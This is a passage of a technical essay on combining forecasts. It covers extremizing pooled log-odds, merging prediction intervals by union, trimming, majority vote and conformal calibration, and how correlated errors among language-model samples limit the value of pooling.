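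Averaging log-odds seems better when forecasters give extreme probabilities only for good reasons, but averaging the probabilities themselves is safer when an extreme one could be a mistake, for example because a language model misread the question in one sample out of ten.

### Extremizing

Extremizing moves a pooled forecast outwards. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

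$$t(p) = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a},$$

which is the same as multiplying the log-odds by $a$. With $a = 2.5$, a probability of 0.7 becomes 0.89. With $a = 1$ nothing changes, and a value below 1 shrinks the forecast towards 0.5.

Extremizing can move a combined forecast outside the range of the individual forecasts, which no average can do. If five forecasters all say 0.7, their log-odds mean is 0.7, but extremizing with $a = 2$ gives 0.84. The log-odds mean is easy to confuse with extremizing because it is further from 0.5 than the plain mean whenever differing forecasts all lie on the same side of 0.5. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, adds to the confusion by using "log odds extremization" for the combined step of averaging the log-odds and scaling the result.

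The formula above moves forecasts away from 0.5, which makes sense only if the event had an even chance before anyone looked at the evidence. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) instead defines extremizing as moving forecasts away from the base rate. In its example, it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidence that rain is more likely than usual, so the pooled forecast should be above 30%.

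Writing $L_0$ for the log-odds of the base rate and $\bar L$ for the average log-odds of the forecasts, the corrected version is

$$L_{\text{pool}} = L_0 + a(\bar L - L_0).$$

This is Platt scaling with slope $a$ and constant $(1-a)L_0$. If $a = 1.73$ and every forecast is 30%, it gives a 39% chance of rain. Extremizing from 0.5 with the same $a$ gives 19%, which is below the base rate even though every forecast was above it.

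### Why an average might be too cautious

Baron and colleagues give two reasons for extremizing: noise and missing evidence.

Noise biases the plain mean of the forecasts because the probability scale has ends. Suppose the best available probability is 0.9 and every forecaster's log-odds are off by 1.5, half of them too high and half too low. Their forecasts are 0.98 and 0.67, with a plain mean of 0.82. The upward errors can't cancel the downward ones because there is little room above 0.9. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 0.9. Baron and colleagues say the median also avoids the problem.

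They were therefore puzzled to find that extremizing improved the median too. Their explanation is that forecasters allow for evidence they haven't seen. Someone with one strong piece of evidence may say 0.6 rather than 0.9, because the rest of the evidence could point the other way. This is sensible for an individual forecaster and can even improve their Brier score. But if many forecasters hold different evidence and all say 0.6, someone who knew all of it could justifiably be much more confident. Using a different average doesn't help, since the plain mean, the median and the log-odds mean are all 0.6.

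In their model, this caution multiplies each forecaster's log-odds by a number $c$ below 1, so extremizing with $a = 1/c$ undoes it. Under this model, comparing the median with the mean could separate the two causes, because the best $a$ for the median measures only the missing evidence, and any further extremizing that the mean needs is due to noise.

Satopää and Ungar use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion. They prove that an ideal pool of calibrated forecasts varies from question to question at least as much as its most variable member. A weighted average never varies more than that member, so it can't be combining all the forecasters' evidence. They argue that the median has the same defect.

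Extremizing does not always help. Baron and colleagues note that overconfidence makes forecasts too extreme, which could cancel or reverse the effect of missing evidence. They mention later data in which the best $a$ was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were much too extreme to begin with.

The missing-evidence argument also looks weak for repeated samples from one model. If the samples share the same training, prompt and documents, pooling has little extra evidence to combine, and the median or the log-odds mean already removes much of the noise. The argument is more promising for different models, or for samples that each run their own search.

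### Two forecasters who both say 2/3

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar use a simple example to show how much the evidence behind forecasts matters. Someone picks a coin at random from a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see one flip land heads, and must give the probability that the coin is two-headed. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, and both forecasters say 2/3.

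If they saw the same flip, the right pooled answer is 2/3. If they saw separate flips, the odds double twice, reaching 4:1, so the right answer is 4/5.

When the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, the changes in log-odds add up:

$$L_{\text{pool}} = L_0 + \sum_{i=1}^n (L_i - L_0).$$

This is extremizing from the starting probability with $a = n$, so two forecasters need $a = 2$. The result depends heavily on the starting probability. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who both arrive at 25% from independent evidence. Their combined probability is 10% if they both started from 50%, and 50% if they both started from 10%.

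The right answer isn't always 4/5 when people see different flips, though. In an example from *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021), a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who has seen one flip land heads gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. Two people who saw different flips land heads would both say 2/3, but the right answer given both flips is 3/4. The evidence is less independent here because both flips, and the one they are predicting, depend on the same unknown bias.

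The problem can be much worse. Satopää and colleagues describe four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D. One forecaster learns whether the situation is one of A and B, and the other learns whether it is one of A and C. These two facts are independent, and if both are true, the situation must be A. Suppose the event's probabilities in A, B, C and D are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. In situation A, both forecasters say 0.6, which is right. But they would also both say 0.6 if the probabilities were 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, or 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The right answer could therefore be 0.6, 0.9 or 0.4, and no formula can give the right one in every case using only the forecasts.

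### From averaging to voting

To get a usable rule, Satopää and colleagues make assumptions about how the evidence overlaps. They model the evidence as a large collection of small pieces, some for the event and some against it. The event happens if the total is positive, so it has an even chance before anyone sees any evidence. Each forecaster sees some of the pieces and states the correct probability given the sum of those pieces.

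Let $X_i$ be the sum that forecaster $i$ sees, and suppose that each forecaster sees a share $\delta$ of all the evidence. With normally distributed sums, the forecast is

$$p_i = \Phi\left(\frac{X_i}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If all the forecasters see the same pieces, they all say the same thing and an average is fine. If no two forecasters share any evidence, the best pooled forecast is

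$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sum_i X_i}{\sqrt{1-n\delta}}\right).$$

Satopää and colleagues compare this to voting. The evidence adds up instead of being averaged, so each additional forecaster on the same side makes the result more extreme.

Most real groups are in between. The next table applies their model to five forecasters who each see a tenth of the evidence and all give a probability of 0.6. The factor multiplies the average of $\Phi^{-1}(p_i)$, a scale that behaves much like log-odds.

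| Share of each forecaster's evidence that any other forecaster also has | Factor | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7 | 0.96 |
| 25% | 2.7 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.60 |

Even a modest overlap removes most of the case for extremizing. Going from no overlap to 25% cuts the factor by more than half.

In this model, extremizing a little is more likely to help than to hurt whenever some forecasters know more than others. Satopää and colleagues also use the model to explain why teams of superforecasters, people selected for their record in a forecasting tournament, often need little or no extremizing. They know a lot and work together, so each forecast already contains most of what the team knows. This explanation must depend on the overlap in their information, because when the overlap is held fixed in the model, better-informed forecasters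 need *more* extremizing.

The overlap can be estimated from the forecasts themselves. Well-informed forecasts tend to be far from 0.5, and forecasters who share evidence tend to give similar answers. Close agreement is therefore a sign of overlap as well as a reason for confidence. However, the model assumes every forecaster is calibrated, so an overconfident forecaster would look well informed.

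### Where the square root of 3 comes from

Neyman and Roughgarden ask how much to extremize if nobody knows how the evidence overlaps. Their experts estimate a number, such as next year's economic growth, and each expert reports its expected value given what they know. The person pooling the estimates also knows the prior mean $\mu$, the expected value before anyone has seen any evidence. Their rule moves the plain average $\bar y$ away from the prior mean by a factor $d$:

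$$x = \mu + d(\bar y - \mu).$$

Suppose growth has averaged 3% historically and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and $-1\%$. The mean of their forecasts is 1.3%. Extremizing multiplies the gap between this mean and the historical 3% by 1.42, the recommended factor for three forecasts, which lowers the combined forecast to 0.6%.

They judge a rule by how much it reduces the expected squared error compared with stating the prior mean. They aim to guarantee, in the worst case, as large a fraction as possible of the reduction that someone with all the experts' evidence would achieve.

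Without further assumptions, no rule can guarantee anything. For example, suppose the question is whether two random bits differ, and each of two experts sees one of them. Neither expert has useful information alone, even though the two bits together determine the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume a form of diminishing returns: roughly, each new piece of evidence is worth less the more you already have. Under this assumption, with five experts, following one at random guarantees 20% of the possible improvement, the plain average guarantees 34%, and the extremized average guarantees 41%.

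For $k$ experts, their factor is

$$d = \frac{k\left(\sqrt{3k^2-3k+1}-2\right)}{k^2-k-1}.$$

This is 1.29 for two experts, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten. As $k$ grows, it approaches $\sqrt 3$, or about 1.73.

The proof relies on a trade-off. If the experts disagree a lot, averaging cancels much of their error. If they mostly agree, then diminishing returns imply that their forecasts are already fairly accurate. Neyman and Roughgarden express this as an inequality with an adjustable constant, $c$. When $k$ is large, the inequality guarantees a fraction of about $1/k$ times

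$$2d - \frac{d^2}{4c}, \qquad \text{provided that} \qquad c + \frac{1}{4c} \le \frac{2}{d}.$$

With $d = 1$ (the plain average), the best choice of $c$ is 1.87 and the guarantee is $1.87/k$. If $d$ can also vary, the best choice is $c = \sqrt3/2$ and $d = \sqrt3$, and the guarantee rises to $2.60/k$.

So a factor of $\sqrt3$ makes this particular bound as good as possible. For two experts, Neyman and Roughgarden prove that no rule can guarantee more than theirs. They have no such proof for larger groups, where a sharper argument might lead to a different factor.

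A method with a good worst-case guarantee can perform poorly in an easy case. If all the experts have the same evidence and use it perfectly, the plain average achieves 100% of the possible improvement, while extremizing by $\sqrt3$ achieves only 46%. In an example where ten experts have independent evidence and the answer is the sum of what they see, extremizing by $\sqrt3$ raises the figure from 19% to 32%. Repeated samples from one model are probably closer to the shared-evidence case, where extremizing does harm.

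### Using the factor on log-odds

In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla (2021) tentatively recommended multiplying the average log-odds by Neyman and Roughgarden's factor. Sevilla warned that the theory did not clearly apply but found that the method did well on past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. *AIA Forecaster* also multiplies log-odds, using a factor of $\sqrt3$ that it credits to Neyman and Roughgarden.

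Neyman and Roughgarden's theorem is about moving a plain average *linearly* away from a known prior mean, under squared error, so it doesn't cover this use. They mention in a footnote that other methods exist for extremizing probabilities, and add that this "is not our setting".

If you treat a yes/no outcome as the number 0 or 1, the theorem does apply to probabilities and the Brier score, but only with the linear rule. The next table compares that rule with log-odds scaling when all the forecasters agree, using a factor of $\sqrt3$ for both.

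| Prior | Forecast | Linear rule, from the prior | Log-odds scaling, from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 (after capping) | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

If the prior is 0.5 and the forecasts are moderate, the two rules give similar results. For more confident forecasts, scaling the log-odds is arguably better, because the linear rule can give a probability above 1, and capping it at 1 risks an infinite log score. But when the prior is low, the two rules move the forecast in opposite directions, and the theorem supports the linear one.

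Sevilla also proposed moving the log-odds away from the historical base rate when that rate stays fairly constant over time, but recommended this more hesitantly, mainly because it lacked academic precedent. This version at least moves the forecast in the right direction, but its factor still comes from a theorem about a different rule. The theorem also assumes calibrated experts, so it doesn't justify extremizing the forecasts of an overconfident AI model.

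## Theory: taking the union of intervals, and narrower alternatives

A model that answers with a 90% interval gives only two points of its distribution, so most methods for averaging distributions don't apply directly. The most cautious way to merge such intervals is to take their union, which keeps every value that any of them contains.

In the example with three normal forecasts, whose means are 8, 10 and 12, the 90% intervals are about 4.7 to 11.3, 6.7 to 13.3 and 8.7 to 15.3. Their union runs from 4.7 to 15.3. The envelope, which runs from the lowest endpoint to the highest, is the same here because the intervals overlap.

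The union and the envelope differ when there is a gap between the intervals. Suppose half of a model's samples give a weight in pounds, as 90 to 110, and the other half give it in kilograms, as 40 to 50. The union is those two ranges. The envelope runs from 40 to 110, so it also includes the values between 50 and 90, which are outside every sample's interval.

### The union's unknown level

The union contains every individual interval, so it covers the truth at least as often as the best of them. How much more often depends on how the errors are related.

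Suppose two models each give 90% intervals that are too high on 5% of questions and too low on another 5%. If their errors are independent, both intervals miss on 1% of questions, so the union covers the truth on 99%. In half of those double misses, one interval is too low and the other too high, so the truth lies between them. The envelope includes that gap and therefore covers 99.5%. If the two models always give the same interval, the union and the envelope both cover 90%.

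The same problem arises with the union from 4.7 to 15.3. The linear pool of the three normals gives that range a probability of 96%, and their quantile average gives it 99%. Its coverage depends on the typical squared error of the pooled mean of 10. If the errors are normal, the union covers the truth almost always when that squared error is 1.33, 96% of the time when it is 6.67, and 92% when it is 9.33. You can't determine from the three intervals alone which squared error is right, so you can't justify a coverage level for the union.

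### More samples, wider union

Adding a sample can widen the union or leave it unchanged, but never narrow it. Suppose a model's intervals are all 6.6 wide and their midpoints scatter normally with a standard deviation of 2. The envelope is then about 10 wide on average with three samples, 12.7 with ten and 16.6 with a hundred.

A single extreme sample can make the envelope far too wide. If a fourth model joins the three normals and gives an interval of 100 to 110, the envelope stretches from 4.7 to 110. If the true value is 10, the envelope's interval score becomes about ten times worse. The union is affected less, because it only gains a separate piece 10 wide. If 2% of samples are this far off, about a third of batches of twenty will contain at least one.

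### Intersection

The opposite approach is to keep only the values that lie in every interval, which for the three normals gives 8.7 to 11.3. This intersection can be empty, and it misses the true value whenever any of the intervals does. If each of $K$ intervals misses with probability $\alpha$, the intersection covers the true value with probability at least $1-K\alpha$, which is 70% for three 90% intervals and 0% for ten.

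*Conformalized Super Learner* (Wu, Leisen and colleagues, 2026) describes both the intersection and the union of intervals as fragile, because one interval that is far too narrow can destroy the intersection's coverage and one that is far too wide can make the union useless.

Intersecting wider intervals restores the guarantee: if three intervals each miss 3.3% of the time, their intersection misses at most 10% of the time. For the three normals, the 96.7% intervals intersect from 7.7 to 12.3. This is narrower than any of the original 90% intervals, which is possible because the guarantee is an average over questions. When the three models agree exactly, the same method gives an interval 8.5 wide instead of 6.6.

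The miss rates need not be equal, as long as they add up to 10%. *Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) chooses the split that makes the intersection smallest on past data. Choosing the split on the same data that set the widths weakens the guarantee slightly, though the effect shrinks as the data grow. Using separate data to choose the split avoids this problem.

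### Rules for the endpoints

Many rules treat the lower ends and the upper ends as two separate lists of numbers. Averaging each list gives an interval of 6.7 to 13.3 for the three normals. This is quantile averaging at two levels, so the width of the result also doesn't depend on how far apart the intervals are.

If every interval contains the truth, the averaged interval does too, so averaging can't cover the truth less often than the intersection, but it can cover it just as rarely. Suppose ten samples each cover the truth 90% of the time, and on every question exactly one of them is wrong by a factor of a thousand. For example, nine of the intervals run from 90 to 110 and the tenth runs from 90,000 to 110,000. The averaged interval is then about 9,100 to 11,100, which misses the truth, and the same happens on every question. Taking the median of the lower bounds and the median of the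 upper bounds avoids this.

Trimming drops some endpoints and averages the rest. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* (Park and Budescu, 2015) proposes dropping the highest and lowest values from both the lower ends and the upper ends, to limit the influence of outliers. *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (Taylor and Taylor, 2020) explains versions that deliberately change the interval's width. *Exterior trimming* drops the lowest lower ends and the highest upper ends, which narrows the interval and suits underconfident forecasters. *Interior trimming* drops the highest lower ends and the lowest upper ends, which widens the interval and suits overconfident forecasters. If interior trimming leaves only the lowest lower end and the highest upper end, the result is the envelope.

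Too much exterior trimming can leave an interval's lower end above its upper end. Taylor and Taylor then set both ends to their mean, which gives an interval of zero width.

Park and Budescu prefer an interval that runs from the first quartile of the lower ends to the third quartile of the upper ends. This interval is usually wider than the one between the median endpoints, but a single extreme forecast doesn't determine its width. They recommend it when most forecasters are very overconfident, and the median endpoints when most are only slightly overconfident. For very small groups, they think the envelope could be the best choice.

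### Turning intervals back into distributions

Another option is to guess the missing curves by assuming that each interval came from a normal distribution centered on its midpoint. A 90% interval is then 3.29 standard deviations wide, which determines the rest of the curve. The merged interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the linear pool of these curves. For the three normals, this reproduces the linear pool's interval of 5.8 to 14.2.

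Unlike averaging the endpoints, this method widens the interval when the estimates disagree. If the means were 0, 10 and 20, the merged interval would run from about −2 to 22. But the method assumes a shape for each distribution, and that assumption may be badly wrong. A range of 100 to 10,000 for a Fermi question probably describes a skewed distribution, and a normal curve fitted to it would put about 5% of its probability below 100, much of it below zero. Fitting the curves to the logarithms would make more sense in that case.

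Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2017) compared simple rules of this kind with averaging in *Combining Interval Forecasts* and found that the best rule depends on how overconfident the forecasters are and how dependent their forecasts are on one another. An analyst who knows neither has little basis for choosing among these rules.

Intervals also give little information about the best single estimate. If a quantity can only be 0 or 1, a forecaster who gives 1 a probability of 15% and one who gives it 85% would both state an 80% interval from 0 to 1. Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, study this problem for quantities with a known range, under a diminishing-returns assumption like Neyman and Roughgarden's. They measure how far a rule's expected squared error exceeds that of someone who knows all the evidence. With two or more experts and 80% intervals, no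 rule has a smaller worst-case excess than always stating the midpoint of the known range, whatever the intervals are.

Narrower intervals would help. For three experts, the best worst-case guarantee comes from asking for intervals at a level of about 30%, averaging their midpoints, and moving the result about 40% of the way to the middle of the range. Real cases are rarely as bad as the worst case, but asking a model for its median as well as its interval takes almost no extra effort.

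### Majority vote

Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, study a rule that keeps every value in more than half of the intervals. For the three normals, a value must be in at least two of the intervals, which gives 6.7 to 13.3. If each interval misses the truth with probability at most $\alpha$, the majority-vote set covers it with probability at least $1-2\alpha$, however the errors are related.

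The proof is short. Let $M$ be the share of the intervals that miss the truth on a given question. The expected value of $M$ is the average of the individual miss rates, so it is at most $\alpha$, and this holds for any dependence between the intervals. The majority-vote set misses only when $M \ge 1/2$. Call the probability of this $q$. These cases alone contribute at least $q/2$ to the expected value of $M$, so

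$$\frac{q}{2} \le \mathbb{E}[M] \le \alpha, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad q \le 2\alpha.$$

With an odd number of intervals the bound is slightly better, because the set fails only if more than half of them miss. For three 90% intervals, the set contains the true value on at least 85% of questions. The worst case occurs when two of the three miss together on 15% of questions, with each pair equally likely to miss. Coverage is 97% if the errors are independent and 90% if the intervals are identical.

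The same argument works for median endpoints. The truth can fall below the median lower end only if at least half of the intervals lie above the truth, and similarly at the upper end, so the median rule also has coverage of at least $1-2\alpha$. The quartile rule fails only when about three quarters of the intervals miss, which raises the minimum coverage to about 87% for 90% intervals.

Here is what each rule gives for the three normals, and the lowest coverage it could have if each input interval contains the true value exactly as often as stated.

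| Rule | Merged interval | Lowest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Union or envelope | 4.7 to 15.3 | 90% |
| Intersection | 8.7 to 11.3 | 70% |
| Intersection of 96.7% intervals | 7.7 to 12.3 | 90% |
| Averaged endpoints | 6.7 to 13.3 | 70% |
| Median endpoints | 6.7 to 13.3 | 85% |
| Exterior trimming, one from each list | 7.7 to 12.3 | 70% |
| Interior trimming, one from each list | 5.7 to 14.3 | 85% |
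| Linear pool of fitted normals | 5.8 to 14.2 | 70% |
| Majority vote | 6.7 to 13.3 | 85% |

Gasparin and Ramdas prove that a majority-vote set made from intervals is never wider than the widest of them, so one outlying sample can't widen it the way it widens the envelope. The set may come in several pieces, though this was rare in their simulations. It can also be empty, as it would be for the three models with means of 0, 10 and 20, in which case at least two of the three intervals must be wrong.

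Actual coverage is often higher than the guarantee. In one simulation, twenty versions of a regression method gave 95% intervals, and the majority vote covered the truth 97% of the time, although the theorem guarantees only 90%. But the majority vote can produce much wider sets than a good model does alone. In another test, four algorithms predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. The majority-vote set covered 95% and was 29.5 wide on average, while one of the four, a random forest, also covered 95% with intervals only 13.3 wide.

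Giving better models more weight in the vote can help, and the $1-2\alpha$ guarantee still holds if the weights are fixed before anyone sees the intervals. For repeated samples from one model, whose order carries no information, Gasparin and Ramdas offer a stricter version that takes a new majority vote after each sample and keeps only the values that pass every vote. The guarantee then holds at every sample size at once, so the user can stop sampling when the interval stops changing much.

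To get back to 90% coverage, you can ask each model for a 95% interval and take the majority vote of those intervals. This works only if the 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. If the models' "90%" intervals miss 40% of the time, the theorem guarantees only 20% coverage.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction corrects the width of intervals using past errors. It needs a set of past questions with known answers. In *Robust Conformal Consensus*, Liu (2026) applies it to intervals in the following way. For a past question with interval $[L, U]$ and true answer $y$, compute

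$$s = \max(L - y,\; y - U).$$

The value $s$ is the distance by which the interval missed the truth, and it is negative if the truth was inside. The correction $\hat q$ is the value in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, when the $n$ past values of $s$ are sorted from smallest to largest. The corrected interval for a new question is $[L-\hat q,\; U+\hat q]$.

With 99 past questions and a target of 90%, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest value. If $\hat q$ is 2.5, an interval from 6.7 to 13.3 widens to 4.2 to 15.8. If $\hat q$ is −1, the original intervals were too wide, and the same interval narrows to 7.7 to 12.3.

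The guarantee holds if the old and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new question's $s$ is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so 90% of the time it is among the 90 smallest and the corrected interval contains the truth. This is true even if the model is bad, but a bad model gets wide intervals.

The method needs at least nine past questions to produce a 90% interval, since with fewer it returns an infinitely wide one. The 90% is an average over questions, so the intervals might cover 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. The errors need a common scale, such as logarithms or multiples of the interval's width, because adding the same $\hat q$ to every interval makes no sense if one answer is in grams and another in millions of people. The guarantee no longer applies if the new questions are harder than the old ones or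 the developer has updated the model.

### Calibrating before or after merging

Correcting each model's intervals before merging gives each interval a known miss rate, which the majority-vote theorem requires. Wu and colleagues do this, then weight each model's vote based on its past accuracy. Their merged set covers the true value with probability at least $1-2\alpha$. When one model has more than half of the weight, its interval alone determines the merged set, and the guarantee rises to $1-\alpha$.

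The union is also useful if the intervals are calibrated first. Suppose one model's intervals were calibrated on medical questions and another's on economic ones, and a new question could come from either field. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that the union keeps its coverage for any mixture of the two fields, though it may be large if the intervals overlap little.

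Calibrating the interval after merging gives the full $1-\alpha$ coverage with any merging rule fixed in advance. Liu tested this with three language models that rated texts on scales such as 1 to 5. Liu calibrated each model on 40% of the data, took a weighted average of the interval endpoints, and then calibrated the result on another 10% to restore the coverage guarantee that averaging had removed.

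Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025) also merge first in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, but they start from single-number forecasts and build the interval entirely from the errors of the weighted average. Their coverage guarantee is exact for exchangeable data. For time series, where the order matters, it is approximate and improves as the series gets longer.

The correction has to be calibrated on the same kind of merged prediction that the user will make. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) examines the shortcut of calibrating on single predictions and applying the result to an average of several. The resulting prediction sets were too large, and got larger as the number of predictions grew. Someone who plans to merge ten samples should therefore calibrate on past questions with ten samples each.

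Merging first is usually better when the same models have answered all the past questions. The merged interval's past errors include any error the models share, so $\hat q$ accounts for it without a separate estimate of their correlation. Calibrating first is more practical when each model has its own track record or the pool's members keep changing.

After the merged interval is calibrated, coverage no longer shows which merging rule is better. An envelope that was too wide gets a negative $\hat q$ and averaged endpoints that were too narrow get a positive one, so both end up with about 90% coverage. The better rule is then the one with the better interval score on questions not used for calibration.

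## Theory: what correlated errors do to each rule

The majority-vote guarantee holds however the errors are related, so it can't show how much a given amount of correlation matters. A simple model can. Suppose there are $N$ forecasts of the same quantity, every error has mean 0 and variance 1, and any two errors have correlation $r$. In terms of shared and own error, the error of forecast $i$ is

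$$e_i = \sqrt{r}\,c + \sqrt{1-r}\,u_i,$$

where the shared error $c$ and the own errors $u_i$ are independent with variance 1. The correlation $r$ is then the shared part of each forecast's error variance.

### The effective number

With a shared variance of $r$ and an own variance of $1-r$, Fortuna and Bertalanič's formula gives the average an error variance of

$$V = r + \frac{1-r}{N},$$

which never falls below $r$. The average of $n$ independent forecasts would have a variance of $1/n$. Setting this equal to $V$ gives the effective number, which is how many independent forecasts would be worth as much as the correlated ones:

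$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}.$$

| Correlation | 5 forecasts | 10 forecasts | 100 forecasts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Survey researchers already knew its denominator as Kish's design effect, the factor by which a survey's variance grows when the respondents resemble one another. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call it surprising that one more correlated expert usually adds very little. At a correlation of 0.5, a tenth forecast raises the effective number from 1.80 to 1.82.

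The model fits at least one real panel very well, the US Survey of Professional Forecasters (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025, *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*). As more forecasters were averaged, the squared error leveled off at about 80% of a single forecaster's for economic growth and 60% for inflation. In the model this level is $r$, so even a very large panel would be only as accurate as about 1.25 independent forecasters for growth and 1.7 for inflation.

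A tempting mistake is to divide the variance of a single forecast by $N$, as if the errors were independent. Schulman, Bynum and Wald (2026), in *Unit-Level Aggregation Breaks Coverage in Causal Foundation Models*, work out the cost for AI models that estimate the effect of a treatment on each unit, such as a patient, and then average over a group. The same algebra applies to $N$ forecasts of one quantity. If the errors are normal and $m$ is the ratio of stated to actual variance for a single forecast, a 90% interval has coverage

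$$2\,\Phi\!\left(1.645\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+(N-1)r}}\right) - 1.$$

For ten calibrated forecasts ($m=1$), this is 77% at a correlation of 0.1, 52% at 0.5 and 41% at 0.9. In very large groups, even a tiny correlation makes the intervals much too narrow. On one benchmark, Schulman and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.02, but 95% intervals for the average over 4,802 units contained the true value in 8 of 40 datasets.

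The formula uses the correlation between *errors*, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five language models, with a correlation of 0.52, were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. The estimate compares the variance of the models' vote counts, 1.17, with the 0.38 expected if the votes were independent. But five perfect models would always agree, and this method would count them as one model even though they made no errors.

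### Averaging probabilities and quantiles

Now let each forecast be a normal distribution with the correct variance of 1. When the forecasts are compared with one another, the shared error cancels, so their expected disagreement depends only on the rest:

$$D = (1-r)\,\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The pooled mean has an error variance of $V = 1-D$. Quantile averaging gives a distribution with a variance of 1, and the linear pool's variance is $1+D$ on average. The linear pool's variance therefore exceeds the error variance by $2D$ on average, as Krüger's theorem implies.

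The next table gives the results for ten forecasts. In the last two columns, each forecast is overconfident, with a stated variance of 0.25, a quarter of the true variance.

| Correlation | True variance of the pooled mean's error | Quantile averaging, calibrated forecasts | Linear pool, calibrated forecasts | Quantile averaging, overconfident forecasts | Linear pool, overconfident forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
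| 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 1.90 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1 | 1.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

For calibrated forecasts, a higher correlation makes both rules better calibrated, but only because the pooled mean gets worse. At a correlation of 0.9, the two rules perform about equally because all the forecasts are nearly the same.

Whether pooling fixes overconfident forecasts depends on how correlated their errors are. If the errors are independent, averaging ten forecasts removes so much error that even the quantile average is too wide. At a correlation of 0.5, the linear pool is slightly too wide and the quantile average is much too narrow. At 0.9, both are far too narrow. A single model's 90% interval covers the truth 59% of the time, and pooling ten models at this correlation raises coverage only to 61% with quantile averaging and about 68% with the linear pool.

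More generally, if each forecast's stated variance is a fraction $s$ of its true error variance, quantile averaging has the right variance when $s = 1-D$, and the linear pool when $s = 1-2D$. With ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.9, these values of $s$ are 0.91 and 0.82. So the linear pool can make up for mild overconfidence, but not for forecasts whose stated variance is half the true value. Collecting more samples barely helps, because $D$ can't exceed $1-r$, which is 0.1 here.

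If the correlation were known, neither average would be needed. With normal errors and no other information about the quantity, the right answer would be a normal distribution centered on the average forecast, with variance $V$. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a consensus distribution that allows for dependence and finds that the distribution is quite sensitive to it. In the formula for $V$, with ten forecasts, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.1 nearly doubles the variance, from 0.10 to 0.19.

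### Extremizing

For a yes/no question, suppose each model sees a clue $x_i$, a number drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. Its mean is $m$ if the answer is yes and $-m$ if the answer is no. The deviations from these means are the errors, and any two of them have correlation $r$. If yes and no start out equally likely, the log-odds that model $i$ should give are

$$L_i = \log\frac{\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12(x_i-m)^2\right)}{\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12(x_i+m)^2\right)} = 2m x_i.$$

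Because the models are interchangeable, the average clue $\bar x$ contains everything that the separate clues reveal about the answer. It has the same two possible means, but its variance is $V$ instead of 1. Someone who saw all the clues should therefore give

$$L_{\text{pool}} = \frac{2m\bar x}{V} = n_{\text{eff}}\,\bar L,$$

where $\bar L$ is the average of the models' log-odds. In other words, the right extremizing factor is the effective number. If the base rate isn't 0.5, the factor applies to the distance from the base rate's log-odds.

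| Correlation | Factor for ten forecasts | Pooled probability if the log-odds mean is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.98% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 72% |

The partial-information model of Satopää and colleagues gives nearly the same factor when each forecaster has little of the total evidence, with the share of overlapping evidence in place of $r$.

This implies that the popular factor of $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73, is right for ten forecasts only if their correlation is about 0.53. For two forecasts the correlation would have to be 0.15, and for a very large number 0.58. If ten samples from one model have a log-odds mean of 90% and a correlation of 0.9, the right answer is 92%, but a factor of $\sqrt3$ gives 98%.

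Here too, using the correlation between forecasts in place of the correlation between errors is misleading. With $m=1$, each model favors the right answer 84% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their log-odds have a correlation of 0.75 across questions, because all the models follow the truth to some extent. Putting 0.75 into the formula would give a factor of 1.3 instead of the correct 1.8.

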